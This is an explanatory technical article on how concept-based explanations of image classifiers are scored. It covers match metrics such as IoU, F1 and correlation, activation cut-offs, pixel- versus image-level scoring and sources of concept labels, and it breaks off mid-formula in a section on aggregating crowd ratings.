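# Quantitative metrics for evaluating concept-based explanations of image classifiers

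## What a concept-based explanation claims and what a score can test

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as a species of bird. A concept-based explanation links something inside the network to a property that a person can name and see in the picture. It might link one neuron to "striped belly" and claim that the network uses this neuron to recognise certain birds. Researchers have often checked such explanations by looking at a handful of pictures and judging whether the name seems to fit. Quantitative metrics replace that judgement with a number computed over many images, so people who disagree about an explanation can run the same calculation.

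Calling something "the striped-belly neuron" makes several claims, though, and a number that supports one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

### The parts of a bird classifier

CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. For each photograph, a single annotator recorded which of 312 visual attributes were present, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. A classifier trained on this dataset processes each photograph in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces one score per species. In a convolutional network, a layer's output consists of channels, each a small map with one number per location in the picture. Evaluators usually pool each map, taking its average or maximum, to get a single number per picture.

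*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any scalar function of the network's input. This includes neurons and pooled channels, as well as quantities that the network's designers did not build into it.

One such quantity comes from a direction. A layer's activations for one picture form a vector, and the network may represent "striped belly" as a direction in that vector space instead of in one neuron. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how to find such a direction by training a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for pictures of striped bellies from those for random pictures. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is a concept activation vector (CAV), and projecting a picture's activations onto it gives a unit. Kim and colleagues warn that a randomly chosen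 set of images also yields a CAV, so finding one doesn't by itself show that the network represents the concept.

A CAV requires someone to pick the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not: it is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*,

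$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, $b$ is a learned offset, and $z$ is a longer vector in which nearly every entry is zero. The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros, in some designs by keeping only the $K$ largest entries. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction, and each entry of $z$ is a feature, which some papers call a latent. Training optimizes for accurate reconstruction and sparsity without using human vocabulary. As Klotz and colleagues point out, "striped belly" may therefore be split into one feature for the stripes and another for the belly region, neither of which matches the concept well alone.

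A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is built with one part that predicts a list of named concepts from the photograph and a second part that computes the species from those predictions. Most CBM work on CUB uses a reduced list of 112 attributes. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies post-hoc CBMs, which keep an existing network frozen and learn only a projection from its activations to the concepts, plus a new final classifier.

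### Five claims that need different tests

Suppose somebody names a unit in the bird classifier "striped belly". At minimum, they mean that the unit responds to the concept, so its activation is high on photographs of striped bellies and low on others. Comparing activations with labels over many photographs tests this claim. The comparison can show only a correlation, because a unit that tracks one striped species, or the reeds where that species perches, can match the labels well without encoding the belly at all.

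They may also mean that the unit responds to one thing only. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a counterexample in ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Its neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so "snow" is a correct but incomplete name for it. Researchers call such units polysemantic. An evaluator can test whether a unit responds to only one thing without naming it, by measuring how much the images that activate the unit resemble each other.

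The claim that the species prediction depends on the unit is separate again, because a network can carry information that it never uses. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines use through intervention. A classifier $f$ with input $O$ uses a property $M$ if

$$P(f(O) \mid do(M=m_1)) \neq P(f(O) \mid do(M=m_2))$$

for some pair of values, where $do$ means that someone sets $M$ instead of waiting for it to vary. The same paper proves that a property can be recoverable from a network's representation even though setting it to any value leaves the output distribution unchanged. The gap also turns up in practice, and in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches plus one summary token, after training it to count objects. In the middle layers, the patches showing objects revealed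 little to a readout but strongly affected the answer when the experimenters replaced their activations. The summary token was readable in those same layers and gained influence only in the last ones. One counting network cannot show how common such mismatches are, but it is enough to rule out treating a good match as evidence of reliance, or a poor match as evidence against it.

In a plain CBM, the species classifier receives only the concept scores, so its predictions depend on them by design. It is still uncertain whether each score measures the concept it is named after. Saralajew and colleagues describe how a "curved beak" score can depend on cues to the species elsewhere in the image. If a person then corrects that score by looking at the beak, the classifier receives a value that means something different from what it learned. Species accuracy cannot reveal this problem, since Schmalwasser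 and colleagues got competitive accuracy even after replacing learned concepts with random projections. Concept accuracy can also miss it, because the usual CUB labels are identical for every photograph of a species. A model that recognises the species can therefore predict all 112 labels without detecting the individual concepts in the image.

The most demanding claim is that changing the unit changes the output in the way its name implies. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the prediction for a Tropical Kingbird, which has a yellow chest, to Gray Kingbird, a similar species with a gray one. If the prediction had changed to an unrelated duck, the classifier would still have depended on the feature, but the name would have been a poor guide to the feature's effect. A few selected examples cannot establish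 how often predictions change as the names imply. The same claim matters for CBMs, which are meant to let people correct a model's output by correcting its concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that replacing predicted concept values with true ones substantially improved accuracy on birds, although a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts.

| Claim, for "striped belly" | What the evaluator does | Type of score |
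|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to striped bellies | Compares activations with concept labels over many images | Match score, such as an overlap or a correlation |
| The unit responds to one thing only | Compares the images that activate the unit with each other | Consistency score, with no name needed |
| The species prediction depends on the unit | Shifts or removes the activation and records the change in species scores | Sensitivity or ablation score |
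| The bottleneck's "striped belly" score means striped belly | Hides the belly, locates the evidence behind the score, measures how much species information the score carries | Grounding and leakage scores |
| Changing the unit changes the output as named | Strengthens or suppresses the unit and separates expected from unexpected changes | Steering or suppression score, with off-target effects |

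*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) makes a related distinction for language models between input-based evaluation, which concerns what activates a component, and output-based evaluation, which concerns what happens when someone manipulates it. An input-based score, however high, does not test the claims about reliance and steering.

### Two vectors and a probing dataset

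To compute a match score, an evaluator first fixes a probing dataset, a set of images $D = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$ on which to record the unit. The activation vector $a_k$ lists the activation of unit $k$ on every image in $D$. The concept vector $c_t$ lists, for the same images in the same order, whether concept $t$ is present: 1 or 0, or a fraction if several raters disagree or a model supplies a probability. With six photographs, a "striped belly" unit might have

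$$a_k = (5.1,\ 4.0,\ 0.2,\ 0,\ 0.1,\ 0), \qquad c_t = (1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0).$$

The third bird has a striped belly, but the unit barely activates for it. Oikarinen and colleagues rewrote the evaluations from 19 earlier studies as functions of these two vectors, including some that seem very different, such as crowdsourced ratings and pixel-by-pixel overlap.

They also insist that the images used for scoring be different from those used to find the explanation. The reason is that naming a unit is itself a search. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as picking, from a set $C$ of candidate concepts, the one with the highest measured similarity to the unit on $D$. With a thousand candidates, the winner is partly the best name and partly the luckiest. If the similarity is plain accuracy, their bound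 guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that every candidate's measured score lies within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2|D|}}$$

of its true value. For 1,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.043 for one concept fixed in advance and 0.073 for the winner among 1,000 candidates. Ten thousand images bring the latter down to 0.023. Some scores use only the images on which the unit is active, and then only those images count: 500 active images out of the 10,000 give a margin of 0.10. These are worst-case guarantees, so the typical error is smaller. On fresh images the search is over, the name is fixed, and the single-concept margin applies. Oikarinen and Weng accordingly fit explanations on 70% of their probing images, tune on 10% and score on the remaining 20%.

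Testing on held-out images rules out success by luck, but not success due to a bias that both sets of images share. If every striped belly in the collection appears in front of reeds, a detector that responds to reeds will also pass on the held-out images.

### Why top-activating images are not enough

The most common check is far simpler. Researchers sort the images by activation, show people the top ten or fifteen, and ask whether the name fits. This check is popular largely because it is cheap. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three raters label a full probing dataset for one unit and one name would cost about $600.

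The top images, however, show only the extreme tail of the activations, a limitation that Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) also raise in *CoSy*. To measure how much of a channel's effect lies outside that tail, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On average, the 15 most activating images accounted for 0.26% of a channel's total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top tenth for 31%. The top 100 images matter more than average ones, since they make up only 0.2% of the dataset, but nearly all of the effect comes from other images. The measure adds up absolute changes, so thousands of tiny shifts on ordinary images can outweigh a few decisive ones. The figures are therefore somewhat less informative for readers who care mainly about decisive shifts.

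Images further down the activation ranking often show something else, too. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which names neurons using the vision-language model CLIP, reports that its names fit the top 0.1% of images fairly well, but that the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different concepts. Names for colours held up better than names for higher-level concepts. The paper attributes the drift partly to its probing dataset, which contains few images of each higher-level concept. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) clustered each neuron's activations from lowest to highest and searched for the best label for each cluster. They found that different kinds of label fit different ranges, and that the network used several ranges in its decisions.

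A second defect would remain even if every image in the active range showed the concept. Images that show the concept but don't activate the unit never appear among the top images. In the six-photograph example, a rater who sees the two most activating pictures sees two striped bellies and approves the name, but never sees the third bird. This favours names that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that is active on a dog, a cat and another dog, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" fits all three active images, but so does "animal", and a rater who sees only those three has no grounds for preferring "pet". The rater estimates the share of active images that show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues call this share recall, because they treat the concept as a predictor of the activation. Yan and colleagues treat the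 unit as a predictor of the concept and call the same share precision, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which convention applies.

Highlighting the most active patch in each image does not fix the method, at least for vision transformers, because these networks mix information across the whole image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the patch where a feature is active is often not the patch that causes it to activate. One "roaring face" feature, for example, needed eyes and a nose in the image as well as an open mouth. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even coherent top images may not establish that the feature influences the prediction.

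Numerical scoring of named units began in earnest with *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a dataset in which objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours are labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, and tested every unit as a detector of each of 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they kept the locations with the top 0.5% of activations and computed intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by these locations and the labelled concept divided by the total area the two cover. A unit counted as a detector if its best concept scored above 0.04. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that this method could not score concepts without labels.

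One of their experiments shows why this needed its own metric. When they randomly rotated a layer's activation space, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Classification accuracy could not have revealed this drop, because the rotation preserves all the information available to later layers.

IoU penalises over-broad names that top images would not rule out, because it counts labelled regions where the unit does not activate. But the 0.5% threshold still restricts the method to each unit's highest activations. To validate the names, Bau and colleagues again used top images, showing raters the 15 that most activated each unit. Among units in the test network's last convolutional layer that people could name reliably, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human ones.

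## Scoring how well a unit matches its concept name

Once an evaluator has an activation vector and a concept vector, scoring the match is simple arithmetic, but researchers have done it in many different ways. Most of the 19 studies that Oikarinen and colleagues rewrote in terms of these vectors used one or two scores and gave little reason for choosing them. In their framework, NeuronEval, every score has the form

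$$s = s_M(a_k, c_t),$$

where $M$ is the metric. An evaluator then makes four choices: the metric, the source of the concept labels, the granularity (one number per image or one per pixel) and the probing dataset. Network Dissection combined IoU with human labels, pixels and the Broden images. Oikarinen and Weng, for their linear explanations, combined Pearson correlation with labels from a vision-language model, whole images and ordinary validation photographs. If the two methods gave a unit different scores, any of the four choices could be responsible.

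The evaluation of MILAN, a neuron-captioning method, compares each caption with a description written by people who saw the unit's top images. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust this approach because it assumes that each unit has one correct description, but polysemantic units respond to several concepts.

### Which side counts as the truth

NeuronEval uses the concept to predict the unit's activity, so the concept label is the prediction and the activity is the ground truth. An image is a true positive (TP) if the concept is present and the unit is active, a false positive (FP) if the concept is present but the unit is inactive, and a false negative (FN) if the concept is absent but the unit is active.

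Recall is therefore the share of active images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit. Yan and colleagues follow the opposite convention, which swaps FP with FN and therefore recall with precision. F1, IoU, correlation and cosine similarity are the same under both conventions. At pixel level, La Rosa and colleagues call NeuronEval's recall "activation coverage" and its precision "detection accuracy".

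The pets neuron from the previous section, active on the first three of six images (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo), shows what each score rewards. Oikarinen and colleagues score four candidate names:

| Name | Concept vector | TP | FP | FN | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
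| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to both dogs and cats, only IoU scores "pet" above "animal", "dog" and "cat". Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", so it cannot detect a name that is too broad. Precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow.

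The result for "animal" also depends heavily on the probing dataset. If the dataset had ten pictures each of bears, monkeys and flamingos instead of one each, precision and IoU would both fall from 0.5 to 3/33, or about 0.09, even though the neuron and the name would be the same. Recall would remain 1. Scores from different probing datasets are therefore hard to compare, even when the metric is the same.

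### The formulas

The table below applies the common scores to the "striped belly" unit from the previous section, with $a_k = (5.1, 4.0, 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0)$ and $c_t = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)$. For scores that need a yes-or-no activation, the two images with the highest activations count as active, which gives TP = 2, FP = 1 and FN = 0. In the formulas, $a_i$ and $c_i$ are the entries for image $i$, and a bar denotes a mean.

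| Score | Formula | Plain reading | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | Share of active images that show the concept | 1.00 |
| Precision | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | Share of concept images that activate the unit | 0.67 |
| F1 | $\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$ | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.80 |
| IoU | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$ | Images with both, divided by images with either | 0.67 |
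| AUC | $P(c_i>c_j)+\frac12P(c_i=c_j)$, with $i$ active and $j$ inactive | Chance that an active image has the higher concept label, with ties counting half | 0.88 |
| Inverse AUC | $P(a_i>a_j)+\frac12P(a_i=a_j)$, with the concept in $i$ but not in $j$ | Chance that a concept image activates the unit more than another image does | 1.00 |
| AUPRC | $\sum_m (R_m-R_{m-1})P_m$ | Average precision as the label threshold loosens and recall rises | 0.67 |
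| Pearson correlation | $\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2\sum_i(c_i-\bar c)^2}}$ | How closely activation and label rise and fall together | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity | $\frac{\sum_i a_ic_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\sum_i c_i^2}}$ | How closely the two vectors point the same way | 0.83 |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | $\bar a_{c=1}-\bar a_{c=0}$ | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 3.07 |

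The same unit and name thus score from 0.67 to a perfect 1.00 depending on the metric, excluding MAD, which has no upper limit. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend F1, IoU, AUPRC, correlation or cosine because the other scores in the table failed at least one of their two checks with altered labels.

F1 and IoU are really the same score on two scales. Because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), they always rank candidate names identically. A fixed pass mark does not carry over, however: an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077. IoU is also tied to precision and recall by

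$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1,$$

which is handy for checking published figures. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) scores a scene classifier's units using concept masks that a segmentation model predicted. In one setting it reports an activation coverage of 0.255 and a detection accuracy of 0.376, which imply an IoU of 0.179, exactly the reported value. The identity holds for each unit but not necessarily for averages over units, so a small mismatch in a table of averages isn't proof of an error.

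AUC comes in two versions, and papers often don't specify which one they use. NeuronEval's plain AUC turns the activations into yes or no and ranks images by their concept labels. Vision papers more often use what NeuronEval calls inverse AUC, which turns the concept labels into yes or no and ranks images by activation. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), for example, uses inverse AUC to choose names for units. Inverse AUC uses only the order of the activations, so it gives the striped-belly unit a perfect score because the third bird's activation of 0.2 is still higher than the 0.1 of the strongest image without the concept. Pearson correlation also uses the sizes of the activations and drops to 0.72. Inverse AUC is fairer for testing the claim that the unit ranks striped bellies first, while correlation is fairer for testing the claim that its activation follows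 the presence of striped bellies.

AUPRC is most useful when labels are graded, for example as the fraction of raters who saw the concept. In the formula, $R_m$ and $P_m$ are the recall and precision when only images with a label of at least $\tau_m$ count as showing the concept, and the sum runs from the strictest threshold to the loosest. With yes-or-no labels, only one threshold is informative, so AUPRC adds little to recall and precision. NeuronEval also has an inverse version of this score, which thresholds the activations instead of the labels.

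Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean, and this step matters more than it seems. Suppose a constant 10 is added to every activation of the striped-belly unit. The next layer could cancel the change by adjusting its bias, so the network would compute the same function. Yet the cosine for "striped belly" falls from 0.83 to 0.79, while the cosine for "bird", which is present in all six photographs, rises from 0.59 to 0.98. The correct name loses to one that distinguishes nothing. Oikarinen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding 1 to the concept neurons of a bottleneck model trained on CUB. Cosine had separated correct names from incorrect ones well, but it almost completely lost this ability, while every other metric gave the same result as before. (Their text and their table disagree on the exact figures, though not on the collapse.)

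Correlation is undefined for a concept that every probing image contains, because the label never varies and the denominator is zero. An evaluator must add images without the concept before computing the score.

Doubling all of a unit's activations doubles its MAD score. MAD can therefore rank names for one unit, but comparing units requires normalisation first.

### Deciding when a unit is active

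Recall, precision, F1, IoU and plain AUC all need a cut-off that turns activations into yes or no. NeuronEval uses top-α, which counts the fraction α of images with the highest activations as active. It rounds the concept vector, so a label of 0.5 or more counts as present.

A small change in α can change which name wins. Suppose the first two photographs in the striped-belly example, and no others, have a water background. The two names then have these IoU scores:

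| Images counted as active | Lowest active value | IoU, "striped belly" | IoU, "water background" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 of 6 | 4.0 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Top 3 of 6 | 0.2 | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Top 4 of 6 | 0.1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

At the strictest threshold, the unit looks like a perfect water detector, but loosening it to include one more image makes the unit look like a perfect striped-belly detector. Labels are more stable on real datasets because a single image has little effect, but La Rosa and colleagues found that moving the threshold changed the labels of real units too, favouring some categories of concept over others.

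Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cut-off α separately for each metric, using a random 5% of units whose correct names they knew, and then scored the remaining units. For hidden units, whose correct names nobody knows, they used Network Dissection's 0.5%. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports that this value is still common. An evaluator who instead tries several cut-offs on the units under test and keeps the highest score needs fresh images, just as for a search over names.

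The cut-off also limits how high IoU can go. If a unit is active on a fraction α of the data and the concept is present on a fraction γ, then

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(\alpha, \gamma)}{\max(\alpha, \gamma)}.$$

With α at 0.005, a concept that covers 5% of the pixels can score at most 0.10, even if every active pixel lies on it. A concept that covers more than 12.5% cannot reach 0.04, Network Dissection's threshold for calling a unit a detector. (Network Dissection leaves out images that have no labels in the concept's category, so both fractions refer to the images that remain.)

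*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best units shown reached an IoU of only 30%. These values are low partly because a strict activation cut-off forces IoU down. For a single concept, 0.04 is also well above chance, since a unit active on a random 0.5% of pixels would have an expected IoU of about 0.005 with a concept covering 5% of them. But Network Dissection keeps the best match among 1,197 concepts, and objects tend to occupy typical places in a photograph, so a meaningless unit could score higher than that. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the relative order of the networks. This supports using the threshold to compare networks, but it is much weaker support for saying that a particular unit with an IoU of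 0.05 detects its concept.

Loosening the cut-off raises IoU but doesn't necessarily improve the explanation. When La Rosa and colleagues divided the activations of ResNet-18 units into five ranges, the average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. But 93% of the labels in the lowest range were "default labels" such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the method also assigned to untrained networks. Running the same evaluation on an untrained network is therefore an easy and informative control, because a score that is just as high without training does not depend on what the network learned.

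### Pixels or whole images

A pixel-level score tests whether the unit is active where the concept is, while a whole-image score tests only whether the two occur in the same image. For the pixel version, Bau and colleagues enlarge a channel's small activation map to the size of the annotation by interpolation, apply the cut-off, and compare the result with the concept's mask. They add up the overlaps over the whole dataset before dividing:

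$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of active pixels in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. Because the sums count pixels, one close-up of a bird can outweigh dozens of distant ones, whereas a whole-image score gives each image equal weight. The large number of pixels isn't a reason for extra confidence, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent and the margins of error in the previous section depend on the number of images.

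La Rosa and Gilpin show the benefit of the extra detail with a small example. An image has six locations, and the unit is active at locations 1, 2 and 3. Concept A covers locations 1, 2, 5 and 6, concept B covers 1, 2 and 4, and concept C covers 1, 3, 5 and 6. Their pixel-level IoU scores are 2/5, 2/4 and 2/5, so B fits best. At the whole-image level, the unit is active and all three concepts are present, so this image gives no reason to prefer one over another.

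Scores are harder to interpret when names combine several concepts. Many pixel-level methods use beam search to find logical combinations, adding one concept at a time and keeping only the most promising candidates. In the example, a search that keeps just the best candidate starts with B at 0.50, moves to "A AND B" at 0.67, and cannot improve by adding C. It misses "(C AND NOT A) OR B", which scores 0.75, because the first half, "C AND NOT A", scores only 0.33. Practical searches keep several candidates, yet La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10–40% of earlier beam-search explanations were suboptimal when concepts overlapped. A low score may therefore result from a poor search. Extra terms can also raise IoU artificially, so a higher score may reflect only a longer formula.

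Image-level and pixel-level scores can differ widely for the same units. For single-concept names in ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues found that units were active somewhere on the concept in 58% of the images containing it, on average, but on only 15% of the concept's pixels. A unit named "bird" that responds only to a bird's eye could produce this pattern. It would respond reliably to images of birds but score low at the pixel level because it isn't active on the wings.

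Whole-image scoring needs no masks and works for units that have no meaningful location. It also avoids penalising a vision-transformer feature for being active on a different patch from the one that caused the activation. The evaluator must still choose how to pool each activation map into one number, and this choice matters most for small objects. For example, a 7-by-7 map with a single activation of 9.8 and zeros elsewhere has the same average as a map with 0.2 everywhere. Maximum pooling distinguishes the two maps, giving 9.8 and 0.2, but one stray activation can determine the result.

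*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) takes the whole-image approach and applies the same three scores to averaged ResNet channels and to SAE features. The first is inverse AUC between pictures generated from the name and random pictures. The second is the Pearson correlation between the unit's activations and graded labels from the vision-language model SigLIP. The third is the unit's mean activation on the generated pictures, divided by its maximum activation on the probing dataset. The third score uses no comparison images, and Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that a unit could score highly on it while also responding strongly to pictures for many other names.

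### Applying the scores to directions and features

For a direction $w$, the evaluator projects each image's activation vector $x$ onto it and scores the values $w^{\top}x$ with the same formulas. Correlation is convenient here because it does not depend on the length of $w$ or any constant offset, though flipping the direction reverses the sign of the score. A CAV already has a name, but it still needs testing on images not used to train it. Oikarinen and colleagues criticise the original CAV work for never evaluating whether its directions were good ones.

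Top-α can mark too many images as active when applied to SAE features. If a feature is non-zero on 0.1% of images and α is 0.5%, the cut-off is zero, and a rule that accepts activations "at or above the cut-off" marks every image as active. Counting only non-zero activations as active avoids this error.

Directions found without labels need concept names before they can be scored. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) describe an early procedure for this in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*. They rotate a layer's activation space until each location in an image activates only a few of the new directions. Each direction $w_i$ has a learned threshold $b_i$, and a location counts as active when $w_i^{\top}x > b_i$. They then assign each direction the concept with the highest pixel-level IoU on the training split of Broden, and recompute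 the IoU for that concept alone on the validation split.

Doumanoglou and colleagues summarise a whole set of directions by counting how many exceed an IoU threshold and integrating the count over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This integral equals the sum of the directions' validation IoUs. A second summary counts distinct concepts instead of directions, which equals the sum of the best IoU for each name. If two directions named "car" score 0.30 and 0.20 and one named "sky" scores 0.10, the first summary is 0.60 and the second is 0.40. Neither summary divides by the number of directions, so a larger set has an advantage.

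The learned directions generally beat the network's own channels on the first summary once training penalized directions that were almost never active. On the second, the gain was clear for ResNet-18 but absent for VGG-16, another convolutional network. The comparison also used different cut-offs, with learned thresholds for the directions and the top 0.5% for the channels. A looser cut-off can raise IoU by itself, so the results don't establish how much of the gain came from better directions. Scoring both sets with the same cut-off rule, or with correlation, which needs no cut-off, would separate the effect of the directions from that of the cut-off.

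## Obtaining the concept labels that a score needs

These formulas all assume the concept vector is already available. Recording a unit's activations takes one pass through the network, but a person or an automated method must decide whether "striped belly" applies to each image. Evaluators get these labels from four main sources.

| Source | Cost of scoring one more name | Names it covers | Typical error |
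|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated dataset | Nothing | Only concepts that the annotators listed | Concepts that are present but unlabelled |
| Crowd workers | $600 for 50,000 images, or about $2 for a well-chosen sample | Anything a non-expert can recognise | Careless or inconsistent answers |
| Vision-language model | Almost nothing, after embedding the images once | Anything the model can recognise | Concepts the model recognises badly, and biases it shares with the naming method |
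| Generated images | Drawing a few dozen images | Anything the image generator can draw | Bad drawings, and control images that contain the concept |

### Annotated datasets

Existing annotations are the easiest choice when they include the concept, but often they don't. Network Dissection can choose only from Broden's concepts, which lack many of the animal species that late units in ImageNet networks respond to. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared naming methods automatically on ResNet-50 in *Beyond Top Activations*. Network Dissection's names reached an average correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the best method. They expect Network Dissection to do better on earlier layers or scene classifiers, where Broden's vocabulary fits.

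Labels can also be missing. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, although many show several things. Bouanani and colleagues describe units that respond to cartons in a collection where cats often sit in them. If a photograph of a cat in a carton is labelled only "cat", the score counts a correct activation for the carton as an error.

Purpose-built datasets can avoid this, but they have their own limits. Klotz and colleagues mention two such datasets. One consists of collages of separate objects, which are much simpler than ordinary photographs. The other, SUB, consists of bird images with substituted attributes and was designed for concept bottleneck models.

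### Crowd workers

Crowd workers can judge names that no dataset covers. In *Beyond Top Activations*, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a name with 15 images and selected those that showed the concept. Each task cost $0.06, or $0.004 per image. At that price, labeling a full probing dataset would cost $600 for one name and $600,000 for a comparison of 1,000 names.

Labelling a random sample takes less work but fails for rare concepts. Each ImageNet class has only 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so a random sample of 180 contains none from a given class about 84% of the time. The concept's labels are then all zero, and the correlation is undefined. If the sample includes one such image, that image can largely determine the score.

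Oikarinen and colleagues solve this with importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then gives them less weight. Let $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde c_i$ be the activation and label of image $i$ after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The correlation is the average of $\tilde a_i \tilde c_i$ over all $n$ images. The estimate varies least when the chance of drawing an image is proportional to $|\tilde a_i \tilde c_i|$, the size of its contribution. That would require knowing the labels in advance, so they use SigLIP's guesses and mix in some uniform sampling:

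$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\cdot\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1/n}{q(x_i)}\,\tilde a_i\tilde c_i.$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the probability of drawing image $i$, $S$ is the sample, and the fraction in the sum is the weight that corrects for oversampling.

Suppose SigLIP's predictions put half of $q_{\text{SigLIP}}$ on the 50 images of a rare class. Then a sample of 180 contains about 72 of them, each with a weight of 0.0025. Their weights add up to 0.18, the average number of such images in a uniform sample of the same size. The uniform part gives every image a chance of selection, even if SigLIP wrongly rules it out, and keeps every weight at or below 1/0.2 = 5.

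The benefit of guided sampling depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per unit, the average relative error of the correlation fell from 68% with uniform sampling to 9% with guided sampling for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99). For concepts that it barely recognised (AUC below 0.6), both methods had an average error of about 27%. Evaluators without a suitable model can sample mainly in proportion to $\tilde a_i^2$, which also clearly outperformed uniform sampling, but by a smaller margin.

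The workers make mistakes in about 23% of judgements, by the study's estimate. (The study's 2025 preprint estimated 13% and reported a total cost of $720, but the published version revised both figures.) For a rare concept, this error rate produces far more false positives than true positives. If three workers judged every validation image and erred independently, a majority vote would correctly find about 43 of the 50 images in a class and wrongly add about 6,700 others.

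Bayesian Rating Aggregation replaces the vote with a probability that the concept is present. Let $\beta$ be that probability before anyone rates the image, and $\eta$ the workers' error rate. If $y$ of $m$ workers say yes, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{ratings})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{ratings})} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2y-m}.$$

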